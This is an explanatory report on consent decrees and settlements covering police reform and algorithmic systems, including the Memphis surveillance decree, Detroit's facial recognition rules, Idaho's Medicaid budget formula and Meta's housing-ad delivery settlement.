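Three weeks later, slow discipline helped keep another police department under supervision. Mann (2026) reported in *Officer shortage, misconduct cases delay Baltimore consent decree* that on 19 October U.S. District Judge James Bredar praised the progress of Baltimore's police but said he could not release them yet. The department first had to address its persistent shortage of officers and overhaul its disciplinary system. The two rulings may well be consistent, since Bredar wanted a new system and Oakland only needed to work faster. Still,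 neither city could have predicted from the text of its decree exactly how much delay a judge would tolerate.

The staffing condition is harder for Baltimore to meet than most of the decree's other conditions. A police chief can rewrite a policy in weeks, but hiring enough officers requires city funding and people willing to apply. A public agency under an AI decree could also struggle to comply, even with willing managers, if it had too few specialists to test its software.

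### Changes in federal policy since 2017

A change of administration nearly stopped Baltimore's decree from taking effect. City and federal officials signed it in January 2017, days before Donald Trump first took office. On 31 March the new attorney general, Jeff Sessions, ordered a review of all the Justice Department's agreements with police agencies, and the department asked the judge, James Bredar, for a 90-day delay. Bredar refused and entered the decree on 7 April. He reasoned that the parties had already bound themselves and could no longer reconsider the terms on their own.

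The department let its Chicago case drop, and in November 2018 Sessions made new decrees harder to obtain by requiring a fixed end date and the approval of the department's senior political appointees. It opened only one new pattern-or-practice investigation of a police agency in those four years, into a narcotics unit in Springfield, Massachusetts. But the decrees that judges had already entered continued in cities such as Seattle, New Orleans and Ferguson, Missouri.

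Merrick Garland, attorney general under President Joe Biden, cancelled the Sessions policy in April 2021 and opened investigations in Minneapolis and Louisville the same month. The department later investigated ten more agencies. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, no judge had entered a decree from any of the twelve investigations.

### How the Minneapolis and Louisville decrees collapsed

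The Minneapolis investigation opened on 21 April 2021, the day after a jury convicted former officer Derek Chauvin of murdering George Floyd. According to City of Minneapolis' *Department of Justice consent decree* (2025), the Justice Department published its findings on 16 June 2023. It had reasonable cause to believe that the police used excessive force (including unjustified deadly force), discriminated against Black and Native American people, and violated the rights of people engaged in protected speech. It also found discrimination against people with behavioural health disabilities in the response to calls for help. Negotiating a decree took almost 19 more months, and the mayor and city council approved the terms on 6 January 2025, two weeks before the change of federal administration.

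Louisville's timetable was similar. Residents had criticised the police for decades, but the killing of Breonna Taylor in March 2020 set off the federal investigation, according to *DOJ moves to dismiss police consent decrees in Louisville and Minneapolis* (Shapiro and Roldan, 2025). The Justice Department published its findings in March 2023 and reached an agreement with the city in December 2024.

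Both decrees still needed a judge's approval when the new administration took over, and the department asked the judges to pause the cases. On 21 May 2025, it announced that it would seek to dismiss both suits "with prejudice", which means it could not bring the same claims again. The Minneapolis judge granted the motion on 27 May. Judge Benjamin Beaton later dismissed the Louisville case.

The department also closed investigations of six other agencies and retracted its findings against them. The six were the Louisiana State Police and the police departments of Phoenix, Trenton, Memphis, Oklahoma City, and Mount Vernon, New York. The Marshall Project (2025) noted that the retractions covered findings of racial discrimination in all eight places.

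In its announcement, the U.S. Department of Justice said that the Biden administration had filed the suits at the last minute, treated statistical disparities as proof of intentional discrimination, and relied on flawed methods and incomplete data. It objected that the decrees would have extended to supervision, performance reviews, staffing and hiring, and could have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Harmeet Dhillon, head of the department's Civil Rights Division, said that such decrees take control of policing from local communities and give it to "unelected and unaccountable bureaucrats".

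Kristen Clarke, who had led the division under Biden, replied that the findings were based on data, body camera footage and information from officers themselves. She accused the department of "patent disregard" for federal civil rights in a statement carried by WCCB Charlotte's *Justice Dept. moves to cancel police reform settlements*.

The department was right about the timing of the suits, although both sets of findings were more than a year old when Trump won the election. Its cost estimate is not absurd, given what Chicago has spent. Its objection about statistics is weaker because it mainly concerns racial discrimination. The announcement did not explain what was wrong with the findings on deadly force or protesters' rights, and those findings alone would have justified a suit. Dhillon's argument about local control is also weak here, because the elected leaders of both cities had agreed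 to the decrees.

Minneapolis kept more than Louisville because it was already bound by a court-enforceable agreement with the Minnesota Department of Human Rights, which had investigated violations of state law. That agreement had its own monitor, Effective Law Enforcement for All. On 10 June 2025 Mayor Jacob Frey ordered city employees to carry out every reform in the abandoned federal decree that was not already in the state agreement and did not conflict with it. The city said it would ask the same monitor to check the work. The order stays in force under later mayors unless one of them rescinds it.

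Louisville had no state agreement to fall back on. *Louisville consent decree* (Louisville Public Media, 2025) reports that its mayor, Craig Greenberg, announced that the reforms would continue even though the decree was over. The city promised its own programme of reforms with an outside monitor, but no judge can hold it in contempt if it falls behind.

### What a judge's signature changes

A plaintiff can abandon a proposed consent decree more easily than one a judge has entered. Before a decree is entered, federal procedure lets the plaintiff drop the suit by filing a notice if the defendant has not yet responded to the complaint. After that, the plaintiff may need the judge's permission, but judges rarely make an unwilling plaintiff continue. Once a judge has entered the decree, a party that wants to leave must show that circumstances have changed or that the police agency has complied.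 The Justice Department said in May 2025 that it was reviewing more than a dozen decrees already in force, and WCCB Charlotte reported that the department would have to convince a judge in each case.

In 2017, Judge Bredar entered the Baltimore decree even though the Justice Department, which had already signed it, wanted more time. But the department had asked only for a delay. In 2025 it asked to drop the cases altogether, and a judge who refused would have had a settlement that the plaintiff no longer wanted to enforce.

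Court approval did not keep the police consent decrees in Seattle and New Orleans in force once the plaintiff, the Justice Department, wanted to end them. Judge James Robart had supervised Seattle's police since 2012 and released them from most of their decree in 2023, keeping the parts on crowd control and accountability. In 2025 the city and the Justice Department asked him to end the rest, and he did so on 3 September. In New Orleans, Judge Susie Morgan began a two-year period in January 2025 to test whether the police department could sustain its reforms. The city and the Justice Department asked to finish early, and Morgan ended the decree that November, more than a year ahead of schedule.

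Both departments had been monitored for more than a decade, so the judges had a long record of compliance to examine before they agreed to end the decrees, unlike in Minneapolis and Louisville, where the decrees were simply dropped. Yet when the city and the federal government both want to end a decree, no party is left to argue against them. Residents who benefit from it can write to the judge, but they usually cannot appeal. A city that objects to ending its decree, or a judge who doubts the evidence, can slow the process considerably. In Ferguson, the monitor was still reporting to the court on the city's progress in July 2025 (Ferguson Independent Monitor, *Independent Monitor's 2025 Semiannual Status Report*, 2025).

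Who sued may therefore matter as much to a decree's survival as when the court entered it. Private residents brought the Oakland case and the Illinois attorney general brought Chicago's, so the Justice Department cannot abandon either one. If an AI decree depended on the federal government alone, any new administration could try to abandon it.

### Memphis: a 1978 decree meets social media

In December 2024 the Justice Department reported a pattern of unconstitutional and discriminatory policing in Memphis, and five months later it retracted the report. The retraction did not affect a much older order against the city's police department, because the plaintiff in that case was the American Civil Liberties Union of Tennessee (ACLU-TN).

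In 1965 the Memphis police set up a Domestic Intelligence Unit, which kept files on civil rights groups, teachers, union organisers and others who had committed no crime. Local newspapers exposed the files in September 1976. When the ACLU went to court to preserve them, the city burned them, according to ACLU of Tennessee's *Formal Demand for Investigation into Violations of the Modified Kendrick Consent Decree* (2026). The suit that followed ended on 14 September 1978 with a consent decree, usually called the Kendrick decree after the lead plaintiff, Chan Kendrick. The decree had no end date and bound all future city officials.

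The 1978 decree returned to court in 2017, after residents discovered a list of 81 people whom the police thought needed an escort inside City Hall. Some had come to the department's attention through protests. Four people on the list sued, but Judge Jon McCalla dismissed their claims because they had not been parties to the decree, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Blanchard v. City of Memphis*. ACLU-TN took over the case. The city argued that ACLU-TN had not been a party either, because the decree named an "American Civil Liberties Union in West Tennessee, Inc.", and no corporation of that name had ever registered with the state. McCalla had to review old charters, board records and a sworn complaint before finding that the named organization was a chapter of ACLU-TN. A decree meant to last for decades should specify who may enforce it when the original plaintiffs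 are gone.

The 1978 decree banned "political intelligence", which it defined as gathering, indexing, storing or passing on information about anyone's beliefs, opinions or associations, along with "any other investigative activity" of that kind. It also banned electronic surveillance and infiltration for that purpose. The definition named no particular technology. In the *Opinion and Order* (2018) of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee, McCalla readily applied it to software and websites that did not exist in 1978.

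Memphis police used social media collators, programs that search public posts across many platforms. McCalla ruled that an officer who searched for "Black Lives Matter" had broken the decree, because political beliefs were the subject of the search. A search for "kill police" would have been lawful even if it turned up a peaceful rally, because the officer would have been looking for threats. The city argued that it was protecting public safety and did not favour one side. Its officers had also collected posts about the Ku Klux Klan, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part the ACLU-TN's Motion* (2018). McCalla answered that the decree banned the activity regardless of the officers' politics.

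A sergeant had also run a Facebook account under the name "Bob Smith". He created it in 2009 to investigate gangs, but from 2016 he used it to befriend activists and get into a private group. McCalla found that this broke the bans on electronic surveillance and infiltration. He also found that the department's Office of Homeland Security, set up to counter terrorism, had in practice become a political intelligence unit. A former commander testified that terrorism took up only about 35 percent of its time.

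The 1978 wording worked less well on storage. When the parties wrote it, keeping information meant deciding to put paper in a file. By 2018 the city's street cameras were saving terabytes of video automatically. McCalla read the decree as forbidding deliberate investigation, so a camera that happened to record a political T-shirt did not violate it. He conceded that the definition's treatment of storage was probably out of date, and warned that algorithms analysing surveillance footage might one day make investigation passive too. If a system scanned every camera feed and grouped people who often appeared at the same rallies, without any officer typing in a name, the city could argue on McCalla's reading that nobody had "gathered" anything.

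McCalla traced most of the violations to poor training. Officers' only guidance was a one-page regulation that did not define "political intelligence", and the police director admitted to only a general knowledge of the decree. The director was also supposed to give written approval for any criminal investigation likely to collect information about political activity, but could not recall doing so. McCalla imposed no fine for the contempt, but ordered new rules and training, a monitor at the city's expense, payment of ACLU-TN's legal fees and a quarterly list of the terms officers used in social media searches.

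The list was a good way to check compliance because it let the court see what officers were looking for. But in August 2020 the court found that the department had failed to report searches that officers made from their personal Facebook accounts. A similar order on an AI system's queries would need to cover any account or device that staff could use for the same job.

That September McCalla updated the decree with 16 changes that the city and ACLU-TN had agreed on. The *Amended Judgment and Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee, 2020) replaced "political intelligence" with "First Amendment-related intelligence", which means investigating someone because of their beliefs, associations or speech. The old definition was broader and covered anything "relating to" them. Police may now view social media for legitimate purposes, including assessing threats, and may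 use undercover accounts to investigate crime. Street cameras may store video if new footage automatically overwrites it, but officers may not deliberately save and catalogue footage for political intelligence.

These changes deal with much of the storage problem, but the new text does not mention facial recognition or algorithmic analysis, although McCalla had raised both in 2018. The text bans recording the names of people at a lawful demonstration to keep a record of who attended. Using software to identify them for that purpose would presumably violate the ban. It is less clear whether the ban covers software that produces the same list as a by-product of another task.

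The city also wanted to loosen the clause that stops it from using other agencies to do what the decree forbids. McCalla's *Opinion and Order* (2020) denied the request for lack of evidence that circumstances had changed. The clause matters more now that federal task forces operate in Memphis. ACLU of Tennessee's *The Kendrick Consent Decree* maintains that police cannot use those partnerships to get around the ban on surveillance.

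In January 2025 the court approved a plan to move day-to-day checking for 18 to 24 months from the monitor to compliance officers, including the police department's own legal advisers. The decree remained in force. On 28 March 2026 officers pepper-sprayed and arrested marchers at a "No Kings" demonstration in Memphis. ACLU-TN demanded an investigation, partly to find out whether the police had kept footage of the crowd, and the city confirmed that an independent investigation was under way. In June ACLU-TN asked the federal court for a hearing on whether the city had broken the decree again.

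## Detroit's facial recognition and Idaho's Medicaid budgets

The Memphis decree is older than the software it now regulates. In Detroit and Idaho, by contrast, people harmed by an agency's software sued over its use and won court-enforced terms written for it. Detroit's terms restrict what police officers may do with a facial recognition match. Idaho went further and promised to replace the formula that set disabled people's care budgets, but eight years after a judge approved that promise, the state was still choosing a replacement.

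### How a false match led to an arrest

In 2018 a shoplifter stole several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. City police sent a blurry still from the store's security video to the Michigan State Police for a facial recognition search. The software measures the face in the submitted picture, called the probe image, and looks for similar faces in a database. It returned an expired driver's license photo of Robert Williams, who had been nowhere near the store, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

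Police then put Williams's photo in a line-up and showed it to a loss-prevention contractor for the store. The contractor had not been there on the day of the theft and had only watched the same poor video, but picked Williams. A detective applied for an arrest warrant and left out facts that would have shown the magistrate how weak both steps were. In January 2020 police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours.

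The line-up added almost no independent evidence. The software had picked Williams because his face resembled the one in the video, and a person comparing photos with that video would tend to pick him for the same reason. An actual eyewitness can make the same mistake. If the culprit's photo is not in the database, the search can only produce innocent people who look similar.

Detroit had bought its own facial recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet. In 2019 the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the department, approved a policy under which a match could never be the sole basis for an arrest. The policy did not prevent police from arresting Porcha Woodruff over a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. They had run video from a gas station through facial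 recognition and put an old photo of her in a line-up. The victim picked her, so police could say that the match was not their only basis for the arrest.

### What Detroit agreed to

Williams sued in April 2021, represented by the ACLU and a University of Michigan law clinic. At first he wanted only an apology and a change of policy, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The city eventually paid him $300,000 (White, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, 2024) and accepted new rules without admitting liability.

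The terms are in a settlement agreement that the parties attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). The order ends the lawsuit but keeps the court's power to enforce the agreement for four years, until 28 June 2028. Otherwise, under *Kokkonen*, Williams would have had to bring a new suit over any breach. The parties agreed that the whole agreement would be void if the judge refused to keep jurisdiction, unless they could agree on other terms. But the agreement provides for no monitor, so Williams's lawyers have to discover a breach before they can ask the judge to act on it.

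The most important rule closes the gap in the 2019 policy. Officers may not arrest anyone, or ask for a warrant, based only on a match and a line-up identification. They need other reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone location records. Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must also confirm that reliable evidence independent of the match points to the suspect. Two commanders must then approve an arrest in writing.

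The line-up rules deal with the other mistakes in Williams's case. Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view a line-up, a rule that would have excluded the store's contractor. The officer running the line-up must not know which person is the suspect and must show the photos one at a time. None of the photos may come from a facial recognition search, and nobody may tell the witness that police used one.

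Detroit police may search only for suspects in violent crimes and the most serious home invasions, and only with still images. The examiner who finds a possible match must get a second examiner and a supervisor to agree. Any warrant request must then include their report, which contains the probe image, a list of the features that make that image unreliable, the date of the matched photo, and the number of other photos of the same person in the database. The number of other photos is useful because a search that finds one old photo of someone but misses several newer ones may well have found the wrong person.

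Detroit also agreed that for four years it would teach officers how the search works, why it can fail, and that studies have found it less accurate for people with darker skin. During that time, the city may not weaken the protections it added during the lawsuit, and it must send the ACLU Fund of Michigan any changes it proposes to the board.

### What happened after the settlement

The settlement required a review of past cases, but the police department carried it out itself. Its Civil Rights Division had 180 days to examine every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which a match preceded an arrest or warrant. For each one, the reviewers had to record whether police had used a line-up and what independent evidence supported the arrest. If they found no such evidence, the department had to tell the prosecutor. The agreement did not require the department to publish the results or give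 them to the judge. In April 2026 the department told BridgeDetroit that it had finished the review, but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings. The public therefore does not know how many other arrests were based on a match and a line-up.

Detroit police now use facial recognition far less. The figures below come from BridgeDetroit for 2020 and 2025, from the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025) for 2023 and 2024, and from the department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) for this year.

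| Period | Searches | Searches producing a possible match or lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | About 69 |
| 2023 | 102 | 40 |
| 2024 | 27 | 15 |
| 2025 | 9 | 1 |
| 2026, to 10 May | 1 | 1 |

The department and Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer on the case, both attribute the decline to the stricter policy. That is plausible, since a match is less useful to a detective who must build the case some other way. Publicity over Woodruff's arrest may also have reduced searches, which were already down by almost three-quarters in 2024, although the new rules applied for only part of that year.

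It is harder to tell whether the remaining use is sound. In 2023, 97 of the 102 searches concerned Black people, as did all nine in 2025, so any errors fall largely on the group for whom the software is least accurate. The department says it has no data on how often facial recognition has led to an arrest or conviction. But its policy requires an annual evaluation of the tool, including how many investigations it has helped, which would be hard to do well without such data.

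The department recorded no policy violations in its weekly reports for 2026 up to 10 May, or in 2025 up to mid-September. These are the department's own figures, and they count only searches that broke the policy. Most of the settlement's new protections concern what officers do after a search. A detective could run a proper search and then arrest the wrong person without independent evidence, and the arrest would not add to that count. Outsiders have few ways to check. Detroit can also ask the state police to run searches, and says its reports to the board include them. When BridgeDetroit asked the state police for their own count, the state police quoted $1,000 for the records.

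The three misidentifications that BridgeDetroit describes all happened before the settlement, as did LaDonna Crutchfield's arrest in January 2024. Crutchfield has sued, blaming facial recognition for her arrest, but the city denies using it, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Woman says Detroit police wrongly arrested her based on facial recognition*.

Woodruff's lawsuit shows that the settlement restricts Detroit police more than existing law does. In August 2025 Judge Judith Levy called her arrest and time in jail troubling but dismissed the case against the officer who had prepared the warrant, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The judge found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The lawyer planned to appeal. In this judge's view, then, a facial recognition match followed by a victim's identification may satisfy the Constitution,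 but relying on the same evidence would now breach Detroit's policy. Police in a city without such a settlement could still rely on it.

### How Idaho calculated care budgets

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for support that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of an institution. The state reassesses each person every year. Under the system at issue in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an assessor conducted a standard interview called the Scales of Independent Behavior–Revised (SIB-R), and a computer program scored the answers. A separate *budget tool* that the state had built used the results to calculate how much the person could spend on care that year.

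The Washington Times (2016) carried an Associated Press report that some people's budgets were cut by up to 40 percent, while Courthouse News reported some cuts above 50 percent. More than a dozen people sued the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare in 2012, and the case became a class action on behalf of about 4,000 people.

The first rulings concerned the notices of the cuts. Participants could not tell from the notices why their budgets had fallen, so they could not effectively challenge the reductions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho found that this denied them due process, and it blocked the cuts. A federal appeals court agreed in 2015. The ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* estimates that the order restored about $30 million of assistance a year, or roughly $7,500 per class member.

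In March 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill found the budget tool so unreliable and arbitrary that using it to cut benefits violated due process, even apart from the notices. Part of the problem was the data. The state had built the formula from past records, and Ritchie Eppink, a lawyer for the class, has said the state discarded about two-thirds of them because of data entry errors and figures that made no sense. Discarding bad records is normal, but losing that many can skew the formula. If the missing people had more complicated needs than the rest, for example, the formula would underestimate the cost of caring for people like them. The errors also cast doubt on the records the state kept.

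Winmill also found that many participants could not be expected to contest a budget alone. Before confirming a cut, the state had to find a suitable person who would commit to helping the participant through the appeal.

### The settlement and the failed replacement

The state settled later in 2016, and Winmill approved the terms in January 2017. Idaho agreed to develop a new, constitutionally adequate budget tool with an outside consultant and input from participants. It would also send clearer notices, including the written criteria for extra money on health or safety grounds, and pay and train people to help with appeals. During this work, each person would keep the highest budget they had received on or since 1 July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

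The parties hoped to have the new tool within two years. After three years, if they could not agree on a deadline, the class could ask the judge to set one. The rest of this account comes largely from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), in which Winmill decided whether the state was in contempt.

A working group that included state officials, disability organisations and the class's lawyers compared three assessments. The department then chose the Supports Intensity Scale–Adult Version (SIS-A), published by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. The state did not have a working tool by the three-year mark, so in December 2020 the judge set a deadline of June 2022, which the state also missed.

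One obstacle was that Idaho had accepted extra federal Medicaid money as pandemic relief, on condition that it maintain its existing support for care at home and in the community. The department said that federal officials would therefore have required it to run the old and new assessments side by side, so it decided to wait until the condition expired in March 2024. A funding condition meant to protect disabled people gave the state a reason to keep using a tool that a judge had found unconstitutional.

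Winmill accepted that running both systems would be a burden, but not that it would be impossible. The department had not looked for money to pay for it, and its contractor had said it could supply the staff. The department had also made the decision itself instead of asking him for more time.

The other obstacle was the SIS-A manual. In 2021 the class's lawyers asked the state to let participants see it in some circumstances. The state was willing, but the publisher refused. In 2023 Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled that Idaho must either give the manual to participants who requested it for a budget appeal or find another supplier (Lutz, 2023, *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*). The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to begin its search again.

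### Contempt and a third attempt

When the class asked Winmill to hold the department in contempt, the department cited *Kokkonen* and replied that no court order had ever required it to obey the settlement. The argument had some basis. In 2016 the parties had given Winmill a proposed order that incorporated the settlement. He granted the request aloud at the January 2017 hearing but forgot to sign the order, and apparently nobody noticed for eight years.

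The judge corrected the oversight with a backdated order. He also pointed out that in 2016 the department had itself called the settlement part of a future "court-approved consent decree", that the settlement reserved his power to enforce it, and that he had later ordered the department to meet a deadline. Without this record, the missing signature might have deprived 4,000 people of their strongest means of enforcement.

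Winmill found the department in contempt on 31 March 2025, though he called part of the decision close because the department had made serious efforts to comply. He imposed a mild sanction, requiring the department to pay the class's lawyers for one year of monitoring its work. He did not impose a fine that would grow until the new tool was ready.

The class had also wanted to stop the state from using the old tool unless a participant asked for its calculation. Winmill refused, because that change would need approval from federal officials and the state legislature and could delay the permanent replacement. After more than 13 years on the case, he wrote that "federal courts aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

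By then he had appointed a *special master*, a person who does specific work for a judge, to help choose and introduce the new tool. Ruby Moore took the role in December 2024. Medicaid officials held a public update on the search in September 2025, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities, a state body, said that adults with disabilities and parents were due to rate three candidate tools in mid-October and that a choice was expected by the end of the year. After choosing an assessment, the state would still have to connect it to a budget formula, test the result and put it into use. The department's web page about the lawsuit still lists the SIS-A as the coming assessment.

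### Rules for people or a new model

Detroit's settlement is designed to stop officers from arresting people because of wrong facial recognition matches, on the assumption that some will occur. It doesn't require changes to the software. It sets no minimum accuracy and requires no test of how often the software picks the wrong person, or whether it does so more often for Black suspects. Detroit can also keep using the software, whereas the Federal Trade Commission made the pharmacy chain Rite Aid give up facial recognition for five years.

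The police board could adopt these rules in a single vote, without the software maker's cooperation. A judge who knows nothing about facial recognition can check whether a case file contains evidence besides the match and the line-up. But the rules depend on officers following them and on somebody finding out when they don't.

A similar rule would not have been enough in Idaho. Police can solve a robbery without facial recognition, but the state has to set a budget for every participant each year by some method. If the formula is wrong, telling staff to treat its result with caution gives them nothing better to use. The state had to change the model itself, so the remedy depended on a consultant, a publisher, federal officials and the department's own persistence. "Constitutionally adequate" is also a much vaguer standard than Detroit's ban on arrests based on a match and a line-up.

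The parts of the Idaho settlement that worked soonest resemble Detroit's. Freezing budgets at their highest level protected people from the old tool without requiring repairs to it, and the right to an explanation and a trained helper let them contest its results. But the freeze does less for people who joined the programme recently. They have no earlier, higher budget to fall back on and presumably depend on the old tool, with only an appeal as protection.

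The freeze may also have made delay easier to tolerate. It costs the state money, which ought to encourage the department to finish, but it also removes the emergency that brought the class to court. A settlement that requires a new model could address this by strengthening the interim protections each time the agency misses a deadline. Winmill was reluctant to add such terms in 2025, partly because they would need approvals, so the parties would do better to negotiate them at the start.

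### How the lawsuits forced disclosure

Before the Idaho case, the state refused to tell participants how it calculated their budgets, claiming that the formula was a trade secret and exempt from its public records law. It later backed away from that claim. Due process gave the participants a better argument than the records law, because people cannot contest a budget without knowing how the state calculated it.

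The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho applied that argument broadly in a declaratory judgment, which states the parties' legal rights. It recognised a right to inspect and copy the state's past, present and future methods for setting these budgets, including the underlying models, software, spreadsheets, studies and data. That is enough for an expert to rebuild the formula and look for mistakes. The judgment excluded the SIB-R interview book and scoring software, but a separate plan under the settlement let participants see whatever parts of them they needed for an appeal.

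The dispute over the SIS-A manual tested how far this right extends when a private organisation owns the method. The publisher could not make Idaho use a secret assessment, but it could withdraw its product. It had other customers, since 20 states and the District of Columbia used the scale, according to the ACLU of Idaho. Participants in those places may be able to make the same argument, but one Idaho trial court's ruling does not bind judges elsewhere.

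In Detroit the information came out through *discovery*, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The ACLU has published depositions of city officials, the report on the false match, the department's 2017 invitations to software vendors, an internal memorandum about the arrest, and reports by experts on facial recognition, eyewitnesses and police practice. Most of this material concerns how people used the software, which was the strongest part of the case. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* describes comprehensive failures to train detectives. The organisation was able to raise these failures in another court in 2023 in support of a second man who had been falsely arrested.

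Discovery happens once and usually stops when the parties settle, which helps explain why the public has a detailed account of Williams's arrest but no account of what the department's review found in the other cases. The reports that now accompany warrant requests are a more lasting gain, because they disclose the weaknesses of each new match to magistrates and prosecutors.

Disclosure by lawsuit is also slow and can come at a bad time. Idaho had already chosen the SIS-A and was preparing to use it when the dispute over the manual began. Winmill did not blame the department, because apparently nobody in the working group, including the class's lawyers, had foreseen the problem. A procurement term requiring the publisher to let participants see the manual would have revealed the publisher's objection while the state could still choose one of two other assessments.

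## Meta's housing advertising settlement

In 2022, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled a federal housing discrimination suit by agreeing to change the software that decides who sees housing ads. It also agreed to meet numeric targets, which an outside reviewer would check every four months. These terms were more exact than Idaho's promise of a "constitutionally adequate" formula, which was too vague to measure.

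### How neutral targeting produces a skewed audience

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience but usually pays to reach only a fraction of it, and Meta's delivery system selects who in that audience sees the ad. Each time there is space to show someone an ad, the system runs an auction among the ads aimed at that person. Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) lists three things that determine the winner: the advertiser's bid, a prediction of how likely the person is to click or otherwise respond, and the quality of the ad.

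The prediction alone can skew the audience. Suppose a landlord advertises a flat to every adult in a city, and men there have clicked on similar ads slightly more often than women. The model predicts more clicks from men, so the ad wins more auctions to be shown to them. This can happen even if the model isn't given people's sex, because their interests and past activity often reveal it.

Outsiders struggled to prove this, since a lopsided audience might reflect who was online that day. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) solved the problem in *Discrimination through Optimization* by running different ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. Ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85 percent female, while ads for jobs with taxi companies reached one that was 75 percent Black. Only Meta's system could have caused a difference that large. *External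 Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that later audits found skews in job and education ads that may break anti-discrimination law.

### The terms of the settlement

The Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Meta with violating the Fair Housing Act in March 2019. The Justice Department sued on 21 June 2022 and filed the settlement the same day. Judge John Koeltl entered the settlement as a final judgment on 27 June, so it worked as a consent decree despite its title. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the act then allowed, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. That sum is trivial for a company of Meta's size, and the case was valuable because of the changes to the software.

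The settlement required Meta to stop using its *Special Ad Audience* tool for housing ads by the end of 2022. The tool let an advertiser supply a list of people, such as its current customers, and have Meta find others like them. A landlord with mostly white tenants could easily end up advertising mostly to white people. Meta had already modified the tool under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, but Imana and colleagues cite an audit that found demographic bias in the modified version too. Cormican (2022), in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*, announced that Meta would voluntarily drop the tool for job and credit ads as well.

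Meta also had to build a *Variance Reduction System*, which adjusts who sees a housing ad while the ad is running. Once enough people have seen the ad, the system compares the share of views going to each sex and estimated racial group with the share expected from the target audience. If the two differ, it adjusts the advertiser's bid for particular users, which changes the ad's chance of winning the auction. Meta trained the system on past data to find adjustments that narrow the gap. The system receives group totals and a limited summary of each potential viewer, but not any individual's sex or race.

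The parties signed before agreeing how well this system must perform. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) gave them until 16 December 2022 to agree on targets. If they failed, the whole agreement would become void at the end of the year and the government could return to its lawsuit. The government also kept its claims until the system was running. The parties missed the deadline by less than a month, with the judge's permission. Idaho's settlement left the deadline to later negotiation, which gave the state much less reason to hurry.

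### How the settlement measures variance

An *impression* is one display of an ad. *Variance*, as the settlement uses the word, is the share of an ad's impressions that would have to move to a different group for the delivered audience to match the eligible one. To calculate it, take the gap between the two shares for each group, ignore the minus signs, add the gaps and halve the total:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

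Suppose the eligible audience for an ad is half men and half women, but 62 percent of the impressions go to men and 38 percent to women. Each gap is 12 points, so the variance is ½ × (12 + 12), or 12 percentage points. If the ad had 1,000 impressions, 120 would have to go to women instead of men to match the eligible audience. This ad fails a 10-point limit. A 58/42 split has a variance of 8 points, which passes the 10-point limit but fails a 5-point one.

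The settlement calculates the eligible share by weighting each user by the number of ads they saw on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days, so heavy users count for more. If women in the audience use Facebook less than men, the target for women falls.

### Targets and reported results

The settlement's targets are for *coverage*, the percentage of housing ads that stay within each limit, so one failing ad does not breach the settlement. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) reported the targets, which rose in three steps that year, to the judge in a letter on 9 January 2023. The last column below comes from Guidehouse's *Meta VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the reviewer's fifth report. All figures cover ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which the letter described as the vast majority of housing ads.

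| Share of ads within the limit | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10 points | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5 points | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10 points | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5 points | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also beat a second set of slightly lower targets, which covered all housing ads with at least 300 impressions. Even the final targets allowed almost one ad in five to exceed the 10-point limit on race.

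Meta proposed and pays the reviewer, a consulting firm called Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. The settlement required the reviewer to have expertise in algorithmic fairness and barred anyone who had already worked for either side on the case. If the reviewer and Meta disagreed over access to information, the dispute could go to the judge.

Guidehouse's coverage figures matched Meta's exactly, but both calculations used totals that Meta had supplied for each ad, so the match confirms only Meta's arithmetic, not the accuracy of the totals. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on artificial data and estimated how much undersized samples and omitted impressions could have inflated the results. It found that, even allowing for this, Meta would have met every target.

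After one failed period, Meta only had to explain the likely cause and say what it would do about it. After two failures in a row, covering eight months, formal dispute resolution could begin, and the government then had to allow at least 60 days of talks before going to the judge.

### An independent test

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help by running 36 pairs of identical ads and labelling one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on. The ads were really for things like golf, hair products and university courses, because running an undeclared housing ad would have broken Meta's rules.

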